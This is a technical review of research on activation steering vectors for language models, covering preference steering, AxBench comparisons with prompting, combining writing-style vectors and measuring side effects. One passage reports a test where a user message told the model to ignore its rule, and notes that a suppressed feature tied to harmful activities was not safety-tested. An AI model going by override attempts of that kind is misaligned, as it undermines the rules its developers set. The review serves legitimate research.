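Because the features are separate, the researchers could inspect what DSPA changes. GPT-5-mini classified 34 of the 50 most suppressed features as related to managing the conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, compared with 15 of 50 random features. Only five of the 50 suppressed features concerned content. The second most suppressed feature responds to illegal or clearly harmful activities, and Wedgwood and colleagues did not test how suppressing it affects safety.

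DSPA adapts to the prompt but uses the same table for every user. Making a table for each user would require preference pairs from that user, and even 250 is more than most people in PRISM supplied.

### Steering compared with asking

A user can also state a preference, such as cheap restaurants, in the prompt. AxBench, a large test of steering, compares steering vectors with such prompts. Its concepts come from sparse features of Gemma models, for example "terms related to apple trees", and the model must work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it incorporates the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

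Wu and colleagues' method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), learns the vector from preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini writes answers that contain the concept, and ordinary answers to the same instructions serve as the alternatives. With the vector added, training makes the concept answer more likely than the ordinary one:

loss = −log σ(β × log-probability of concept answer − log-probability of ordinary answer)

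Both log-probabilities are averaged per token. The factor β is at least 1 and is larger when the unsteered model assigns a low probability to the concept answer. A second term trains the opposite preference with the vector's direction removed from the activations, so the same vector can also suppress the concept.

The table compares RePS with a prompt, with a vector trained only to imitate the concept answers, and with the mean difference.

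| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| RePS vector | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Imitation vector | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | not tested | not tested |

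The RePS vector beats prompting in one of the two settings with the smallest model and does worse than it in every other setting. Wu and colleagues say that RePS substantially narrows the gap between steering and prompting. It closes 36% of the gap between the imitation vector and prompting on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, but only 4% on Gemma-3-12B and 13% on Gemma-3-27B. Mean-difference vectors, the kind in the Delft thesis, do far worse than either trained vector.

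Steering works better than a written rule when the user tries to override the setting. In one test, the model had to avoid a behaviour while the user's message told it to ignore that rule. On Gemma-3-27B, the RePS vector scored 0.734, compared with 0.275 for a rule placed before the message. This helps developers enforce rules, but it could be a nuisance for personal preferences, which users need to be able to change by typing.

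The 2026 studies don't overturn the AxBench result, because their prompts were weak. DSPA beat the written instruction on MT-Bench with all three models, but two of those models scored lower with the instruction than without it. Participants in the study by Bo and colleagues had to come up with their own wording, without templates or suggestions.

AxBench also favours prompting because a phrase describes each of its concepts. A direction learned from someone's choices may have no good description, in which case the user can't ask for it in words. DSPA comes closest to testing this case because it uses unnamed features from preference data, but those features represent a shared idea of a good answer rather than one person's taste.

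## Thirty-six writing preferences: a test of transfer and combination

Most steering studies test a few qualities, one at a time, on prompts much like those that produced the vectors. But someone who wants help with writing probably has several preferences at once and expects them to hold for an email as well as a summary. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) builds vectors for 36 writing preferences and tests them on new tasks and in combinations of up to four. Some vectors worked well alone, but several lost much of their effect on a new task, and every combination method tried weakened them.

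### The preferences and the vectors

The preferences come from PLUME, a test of whether a writing assistant can infer users' preferences from samples of their writing. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) built it for *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, using GPT-4o to simulate the users. Each of nine kinds of source text has its own set of four preferences. For summaries of forum posts, for example, the user wants headers, rhetorical questions, words in capitals and the style of a tweet. For emails about personal problems, the user wants intense emotion, alliteration, a formal tone and second-person narration.

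Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tried to choose preferences that don't overlap, contradict one another or match what a model does by default. An earlier benchmark included preferences such as "clear", which a model can satisfy without knowing anything about the user.

Subbiah and colleagues took 25 texts from each source, which gave 125 summaries and 100 emails to write. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. To make the steering vectors, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write instructions to show each trait, instructions to avoid it, and everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. Each model answered the questions under both kinds of instruction. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 when the model was told to show the trait or above 50 when it was told to avoid it. Each steering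 vector is the difference between the model's mean activations on the two groups of answers, averaged over all answer tokens.

### Strength and coherence

The researchers tuned each vector separately. They tried layers 16 and 20 with strengths from 1 to 5, and had the model answer five questions at each setting. GPT-4.1-mini also scored the answers for coherence. Among settings with an average coherence of at least 75 out of 100, they kept the one with the highest trait score, then tried nearby strengths in steps of 0.1.

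Without a minimum for coherence, this search would favour strengths that make the text incoherent. For example, an answer that repeats one emoji a hundred times strongly expresses a preference for emojis. Earlier work generally set the minimum at 50, and Subbiah and colleagues raised it to 75 to exclude repetitive or confused text. But the minimum applies to an average over five answers, so four answers at 94 and one at 0 would pass. This may be why some tuned vectors still produced incoherent text in the main results.

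In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) measured how text breaks down as steering strength rises. They steered summaries of chats, news stories and scientific papers for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity. They tested 13 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters and built each vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts. In every model, quality fell substantially at strengths above 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the vector, then at higher strengths repeated words associated with it. Sentiment vectors led models to invent more facts than readability vectors did, and larger models stayed coherent at strengths that made smaller ones incoherent.

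For some traits, there may be no strength that changes the trait without degrading the text. In Llama 8B, the toxicity vector had almost no effect below a strength of 2, but text quality dropped above 1. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the model's safety training. They also tried turning the vector off at tokens whose activations already lay further along it than the average positive example. This conditional steering reduced the damage to the text but weakened control.

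Invented facts are a particular problem for the PLUME study because a coherence score wouldn't detect them. A summary with a made-up happy ending can still read well. Subbiah and colleagues didn't measure whether the steered summaries were faithful to their sources. Most of the preferences concern style, which should make invention less likely, but a preference for vivid imagery or a screenplay format could easily lead a model to add details that aren't in the source.

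### Which styles the vectors produced

Six traits ranked among the ten best in both models: bullet points, step-by-step structure, formal tone, informal tone, rhetorical questions and capitals for emphasis. Another six ranked among the ten worst in both: rhyme, screenplay style, tweet style, question-and-answer structure, third-person perspective and conditional expressions.

Two unrelated rankings of 36 traits would share about three of their top ten, and six or more only about 1.4% of the time. So how well steering works depends partly on the trait. The model also mattered for some traits. Emojis worked very well only in Qwen, and onomatopoeia only in Llama. When steering failed, Qwen produced more incoherent text, while Llama more often left the trait out.

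Subbiah and colleagues suggest that steering works best for traits that follow a model's usual habits and affect the whole text, and worst for unconventional devices that matter only in places. Rhyme fits this explanation well, because steering adds the same vector at every token, whereas a rhyme needs a particular word at the end of a line. But steering works well for rhetorical questions and capitals, which also appear only in places, and badly for third-person perspective, which runs through a whole text.

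Steering may have contributed little to some of the highest scores. The scores measure how much of a trait the text contains, not how much the vector added, and the researchers don't compare them with scores for the unsteered models. Chat models use a formal tone, bullet points and numbered steps even without steering. The results for informal tone and capitals are more convincing, because chat models seldom write that way unless asked.

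### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering vector that works well on average can still have the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found many such inputs in 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's persona and attitudes. They varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured the desired answer's lead over the alternative. That lead should grow as the strength rises, but in several datasets it shrank for almost half of the questions.

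The answer's label was partly responsible, since some vectors worked better when the desired answer was labelled A and others when it was labelled B. The training examples already used both labels equally often, so balancing them can't remove this bias. Like the writing styles, the datasets ranked similarly across models, with a correlation of 0.77 between Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B.

The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied steering vectors on 36 multiple-choice datasets of the same kind, using one model, Llama-2-7B. Braun also used mean differences, computed from pairs of training examples, one with the desired answer and one with the other answer. Two measurements on these pairs predicted how reliably a vector would work.

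One is agreement, the average cosine between each pair's difference and the steering vector. The other is separation, which measures how far apart the two kinds of example lie along the steering vector:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the positive and negative examples along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. Datasets with higher agreement or separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

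Low agreement also makes the steering vector short, because differences that point in different directions partly cancel. The average difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences had the same length, the average cosine between a difference and the steering vector would be the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and below 0.25 for the least. Even in the most steerable datasets, a typical pair's difference would therefore point about 60 degrees away from the steering vector.

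Braun also tried to improve the vectors by adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts. None of the seven kinds of prompt was clearly better than the rest. Depending on the prompt, 29% to 43% of test questions moved the wrong way, and the share for individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%. Braun concludes that the problem is how the model represents a behaviour, and that a single direction may approximate this representation badly.

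The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on agreement alone. Prompts with instructions made the differences agree much more closely, so that ten pairs were often enough to produce nearly the same vector as 500, but steering became no more reliable. Perhaps the differences mostly captured the contrast between two instructions, which is much the same in every pair. The new vectors may also have been at a disadvantage because the test questions used the original prompt format.

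Subbiah and colleagues also made their examples with opposing instructions, so high agreement among the examples wouldn't guarantee a good vector. They report neither agreement nor separation for their 36 preferences, so we don't know whether either measure would have predicted the failure of rhyme.

### From questions to summaries and emails

To test transfer, Subbiah and colleagues applied each tuned vector to the PLUME task that its preference belongs to. Many scores changed considerably. Second-person narration and headers transferred poorly in both models, while tweet style became much stronger in both. Expression weakened for more of the summary preferences than the email preferences. The researchers suggest that summaries are usually impersonal, so adding a particular style to one may be unnatural for the models.

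The comparison between summaries and emails is weak evidence for this, because no preference appears in both tasks. The summary preferences include rhyme and screenplay style, while the email preferences include sarcasm and short sentences. Separating the effect of the task from the effect of the preference would require testing the same vectors on both tasks.

The size of the losses is also uncertain. GPT-4.1-mini scored trait expression on the questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o rated each preference in the PLUME texts from −2 ("clearly contradicts") to 2 ("clearly exhibits"). As Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge, a change in score can therefore come from the judge as well as the task. Some loss was also likely on any new test, because they had picked each strength for its high score on a few of the original questions. Tweet style may have gained because a short summary looks more like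 a tweet than a long answer does.

Tan and colleagues changed less between making a vector and testing it, keeping the multiple-choice questions but adding text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering mostly still worked well on the datasets where it had worked well before the change, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, but its effects were weaker on average. Vectors also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in both settings. This fits the suggestion about impersonal summaries. It is also inconvenient, since people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

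Steering can work on summaries, however. Braun and colleagues used vectors made from separate pairs of texts to control the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries in all 13 models. These broad properties can affect almost every sentence, which may be why they transferred better than headers did.

### Adding two vectors, then four

Suppose tuning gave two vectors, v₁ and v₂, the strengths α₁ and α₂. Subbiah and colleagues compared four ways to combine them:

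- Different layers: add α₁v₁ and α₂v₂ at their own tuned layers. If both have the same layer, v₂ moves down by one.
- Orthogonalised: remove the part of v₂ that lies along v₁, then add both at full strength. If u₁ is v₁ scaled to length one, v₂ becomes v₂ − (v₂ · u₁)u₁.
- Tuned mean: add (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂) / 2.
- Unit norm: scale both vectors to length one, average them and multiply by a single strength α, always at layer 16 or always at layer 20.

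The orthogonalised and tuned-mean methods need both vectors at the same layer. When the two vectors' tuned layers differ, both methods are identical to the different-layers method, so some of the results for these three methods come from the same interventions.

The table gives the scores on the original questions with two vectors applied at once. Expression is the average for the two traits. With one vector at a time, the same traits averaged about 76 in Qwen and 72 in Llama.

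| Method | Qwen: expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method lost between a fifth and a half of the expression that the vectors achieved alone. Only the unit-norm methods kept coherence above 75. One trait also tended to dominate the other. With unit norm at layer 20, Qwen's two traits averaged 63.0 and 49.7, though each figure has a standard error of more than five points.

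How the researchers set the strengths explains much of this pattern. They tuned each vector towards the greatest strength that still allowed coherent text, so two vectors at full strength can easily be too much. For unit norm, they set α to twice the average length of the steering vectors at that layer. With two traits, each vector therefore contributes one average length, about the same as a strength of 1 in the original tuning. With four traits, each contributes half of that, at the very bottom of the range they had searched.

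Subbiah and colleagues also tested combinations of three and four vectors on the PLUME summaries and emails, and the results follow this arithmetic. As they added traits, the traits faded under every method. The unit-norm text became more coherent, while the other methods produced incoherent text. With four vectors, most methods received an average score of zero or below from GPT-4o on a scale from −2 to 2, where zero means no sign of the preferences and a negative score means the opposite of them. Unit norm at layer 20 gave the best balance between coherence and trait strength for Qwen, and the tuned mean did for Llama.

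The researchers note that α probably needs to rise with the number of traits, but they kept it fixed. Their results therefore show that strengths chosen for single vectors don't carry over to combinations, but not whether other strengths would work. Searching for those could take a lot of computation. With two layers and five strengths, each vector has ten settings, so four vectors have 10,000 combinations. Testing each combination on five answers would mean generating and scoring 50,000 texts.

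### Style examples, small models and model judges

These vectors come from examples of one clearly defined style at a time, with hundreds or thousands available for each trait, rather than from human choices. A vector made from someone's choices between answers would mix several qualities and use far fewer examples, so there is little reason to expect it to transfer or combine better. Tuning also pushed each trait as far as coherence allowed, but someone who prefers slightly informal emails may not want the most informal email the model can write.

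The evidence that the judges agree with people is limited. Earlier work checked GPT-4.1-mini's trait scores against human judgments, but only for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, which are very different from writing preferences such as rhyme and onomatopoeia. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose the PLUME score partly because it correlated at 0.73 with a measure of how well an assistant had inferred the user's preferences, but that measure also came from a language model.

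These doubts affect the transfer results most, because the judge changed along with the task. The results for two vectors are more reliable, since the same judge scored single and combined vectors on the same kind of question, and even the smallest loss, 15.7 points, is more than five times its standard error. The finding that some traits steer much better than others is also fairly reliable, because Tan and colleagues and Braun found similar variation by comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, without a model as judge. Exactly which traits steer well or badly is less certain.

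Larger models might keep their text coherent when several vectors act at once, since the larger models that Braun and colleagues tested tolerated stronger steering. Better vectors might also help, since Subbiah and colleagues used only differences between averages, which scored far below trained vectors on AxBench. They didn't put all four preferences in the prompt, so it is unclear whether models this small could have combined them even when asked.

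## Measuring side effects when a model is steered

Subbiah and colleagues scored each steered text for coherence and for the traits they had requested. A text can score well on both and still change in ways the user didn't request, for example by becoming more formal when the user only asked for it to be harder to read. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, developed a test that measures such changes. They asked language models to rewrite texts in specific ways and found unrequested changes in every model family they tested. None of the remedies they tried removed these changes.

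### A text as a point in goal space

The test measures four attributes of a text, each with a fixed formula. Reading difficulty is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which rises with the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. Formality rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. The other two attributes are word count and lexical diversity, which measures how slowly a text starts to repeat its words.

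Chang and colleagues rescaled each attribute so that the middle 95% of 8,303 sample texts runs from 0 to 1. For reading difficulty, this range goes from grade 2.8 to grade 12.9, so a change of 0.1 is about one American school grade. Each text and each user's goal is then a point with four coordinates. If a user asks only for a text to be harder to read, the goal differs from the source text in one coordinate.

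Chang and colleagues chose formulas because a language model acting as judge makes its own mistakes, which would be hard to tell apart from those of the model being tested. But a formula may not match what readers notice, so they checked the formulas by asking Llama-3.1-8B which of two versions of a text had more of each attribute. It agreed with the formulas in 67% of comparisons for diversity and 84% for length, where guessing would give 50%. They report no similar check with human readers.

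### Miscalibration and side effects

Let d be the movement the user requested, from the source text to the goal, and m the movement the model actually made. The steering error is the distance between the two, ‖d − m‖. Chang and colleagues split it into an error along the requested direction and an error at right angles to it:

miscalibration = |(d − m) · d| / ‖d‖²

side effects = ‖m − (m · d / ‖d‖²) d‖ / ‖m‖

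Miscalibration is 0 if the model moves the text exactly as far as requested along d, and 1 if it leaves the text unchanged. The side-effect score is the share of the model's movement at right angles to the request. Chang and colleagues call this score orthogonality, and a higher value means worse side effects.

Suppose a user wants to make a text about three grades harder to read without changing how formal it is, so d = (0.3, 0). The model makes it four grades harder and also more formal, so m = (0.4, 0.2).

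| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steering error | √(0.1² + 0.2²) | 0.22 |
| Miscalibration | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Side effects | 0.2 / √(0.4² + 0.2²) | 0.45 |

The model overshot by a third, and its direction was off by 27 degrees. The side-effect score is the sine of this angle, so it doesn't depend on distance. The score is also 0, the best possible, for a rewrite that moves in the opposite direction, such as m = (−0.3, 0), although miscalibration is then 2.

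A score for reading difficulty alone can't reveal the drift, because it doesn't measure formality and is therefore the same for (0.4, 0.2), (0.4, 0) and (0.4, −0.6). Scoring more texts wouldn't help. Adding scores for fluency and relevance, as AxBench does, wouldn't help much either, because an overly formal text can be fluent and relevant. Testing traits one at a time can also miss problems with controlling them together. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), the rank correlation between requested and measured levels reached 1.00 for a Gemma model when it controlled formality or assertiveness alone, but control weakened when it had to handle both.

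### Spreading the requests evenly

A test drawn from ordinary chat logs would be skewed toward common requests. For example, Chang and colleagues say that people often want a text to be more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter. A model could therefore do well on a sample of real requests while failing most of the unusual ones.

To avoid this, they spread both the source texts and the goals evenly over the space. The available texts were news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, and they clustered in some regions and left others nearly empty. A classifier was therefore trained to distinguish the texts' positions from randomly scattered points. Each text's chance of selection was proportional to (1 − P) / P, where P was the classifier's probability that the text was real, so texts from sparse regions were more likely to be selected.

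The program then created 32 goals for each of 64 source texts. Each goal changed three of the four attributes, chosen at random, by between 0.1 and 0.7. The prompt named the three changes, adding "slightly" to those below 0.2 and "much" to those above 0.5. Chang and colleagues rounded goals and results to the same steps so that a model wouldn't lose points because these words are vague.

An even spread tests how much of the space a model can handle, but it doesn't estimate how often a typical user will see it fail. Choosing source texts without the weights gave similar results, but the goals were still evenly spread, so this comparison doesn't show that everyday requests are just as hard.

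### How far the rewrites drifted

Chang and colleagues tested 16 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, including OpenAI's small reasoning models. None is newer than spring 2025, so current models may do better. Larger models were more accurate about distance, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for Llama-3.1-70B. Side effects barely improved, and the lowest median was 0.718, for Llama-3.3-70B. That model's median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for choosing attribute levels at random.

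A side-effect score of 0.718 means a typical rewrite moved about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. Moving in a random direction in four dimensions would give a median score of about 0.91, so even the best model's score was closer to random than to perfect.

But the score also rises when the model makes the requested changes in the wrong proportions. Suppose a user asks for three equal changes. If the model makes two of them perfectly and changes nothing else, the score is still 0.58. If it makes only one, the score is 0.82. A median of 0.718 could therefore come largely from incomplete rewrites.

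More direct evidence comes from requests that mentioned reading difficulty but not formality. When Llama-3.3-70B made these texts harder to read, it also tended to make them more formal. Its median steering error was higher for requests to move the two attributes in opposite directions, such as "harder to read and less formal" (0.535), than for requests to move both in the same direction (0.404). The largest models in the other families showed a similar gap.

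### Prompts, repeated sampling and further training

Better prompts mainly reduced miscalibration. Chang and colleagues tested eight kinds of prompt on Llama-3.1-8B, including some that listed specific edits, asked the model to plan its edits first, or warned it not to change anything else. Adding specific edits and dropping the warning lowered median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained high with every prompt.

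Generating several rewrites and keeping the one with the lowest steering error worked better. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median steering error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 with one attempt, and its side effects fell to 0.673. So the model can write better versions but seldom does on its first attempt. Each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the error by at most 0.031, so the median would still be about 0.25 or higher after 128 attempts. The method also needs a numerical goal, because it uses the test's own formulas to choose the best rewrite.

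Finally, they trained Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning, rewarding low steering error. They simplified the task to two attributes, reading difficulty and formality, and each request was to change only one of them, so a high side-effect score now does mean that the other attribute moved. The table shows averages over 1,024 requests on new source texts.

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
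|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The original model had few side effects because it did little. Its miscalibration is about what it would have got by returning every text unchanged, and it did exactly that for 13.2% of the requests. Training on the full steering error ended the copying and brought the texts much closer to their goals, but side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's main text gives 0.121 for the trained model, which its table lists for the best of 128.)

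Each of the two partial rewards used only one of the errors in training. Rewarding only the right amount of change in the requested attribute more than doubled the side effects. Rewarding only the absence of side effects nearly eliminated them but left the texts further from their goals than if the model had done nothing.

Chang and colleagues also tested the trained model on requests to change both attributes, which it had not seen in training. Before training, side effects averaged 0.216 when both attributes were to move in the same direction and 0.330 when they were to move in opposite directions. After training, the averages were 0.322 and 0.317. They interpret the loss of this gap as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes independently. But the gap closed almost entirely because side effects increased on same-direction requests. Perhaps a model trained to change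 one attribute at a time tends to make only one of the two requested changes.

Individual rewrites show that a model can control formality and reading difficulty separately. When asked to make a Reddit post more formal but easier to read, the trained model used longer words and cut the average sentence length from 22.5 words to 12.5. The original model also used longer words but left the sentences long, so the text became harder to read.

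### When two qualities go together

The example request for a harder text doesn't mention formality, which under the framework means that formality should stay the same. But harder texts are often more formal, so a user who asks for a harder text may expect a more formal one.

Whether the model's change in formality counts as a side effect depends on what the user meant. Suppose that in human writing, a text that is 0.3 harder to read is usually 0.15 more formal. If the user meant "harder, in the way that harder texts usually are", the goal is (0.3, 0.15) instead of (0.3, 0). The model's movement of (0.4, 0.2) is then in exactly the right direction, so its side-effect score falls from 0.45 to 0, while miscalibration stays at 0.33.

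*C³TG* (2025), a method for controlling several attributes of a text, penalises changes in attributes it isn't adjusting. The penalty is larger for attributes that correlate more strongly with the target. This suits users who want exactly one change, but other users may expect strongly correlated attributes to change too, and those changes are penalised most.

Some side effects are clearly unwelcome. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that telling a chatbot to be concise made it seem significantly less expert, which few people who ask for a short answer want. Cho and colleagues could partly restore the lost expertise and similar traits with extra prompts or activation steering, but this often weakened the requested style.

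Requests to change two attributes in opposite directions avoid this ambiguity. If a user asks for a text that is harder to read and less formal, making it more formal is wrong however the request is interpreted. The higher steering error on such requests is therefore better evidence of a fault than the drift in formality when the user didn't mention formality.

It is also unclear how much of the drift comes from human writing. Chang and colleagues examined rewrites by Llama-3.1-8B and found that, after accounting for the source text and the request, many correlations between attributes had the opposite sign from those in the source texts. They suggest that the model itself creates some of these correlations, but describe their investigation as small-scale.

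### From prompts to learned directions

Chang and colleagues tested only requests written in prompts. To test a preference direction learned from people's choices, researchers would need a baseline, such as the average of several unsteered answers to the same prompt. They would also need scores for qualities such as warmth and rigour, preferably from a reward model other than the one used in training.

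The reward model's embedding space can't replace these scores. It has 4,096 dimensions, so almost any change of wording moves a text mostly at right angles to a given direction, and the side-effect score would almost always be close to 1.

Deciding what the user requested is harder with a preference direction, which specifies the kind of change but not the amount. Miscalibration is therefore undefined until someone decides how much change each step in steering strength should produce. The direction may also include qualities the user doesn't care about, unless the user can correct it, as in Weights to Words.

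If steering has no set endpoint, researchers can measure its effects at a range of strengths. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recommends doing this for the target behaviour, for behaviours that should stay the same and for general ability. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 steering methods in a similar way on two Gemma models. Stronger steering generally increased both the expression of the target concept and the damage to fluency, knowledge, safety and other abilities. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a good prompt without doing more damage overall.

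In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, at strengths that left the text intact. To find side effects, they had a language model score every answer on 67 behaviours. On average, each steering vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. The most common pattern was a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers.

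Many side effects went only one way, and others had opposite signs in the two directions. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The correlation between two qualities is the same in both directions, as is the angle between two steering vectors, so neither can explain these pairs. Similarity measures such as this angle explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Two preference directions at right angles may therefore still interfere with each other.

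Ong and colleagues made their vectors from contrasting prompts rather than people's choices, so vectors learned from preference pairs could behave differently. Their scores also depend on the language model used as the judge. A second language model's scores agreed closely with the judge's, but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering for only four of the 15 main behaviours checked.
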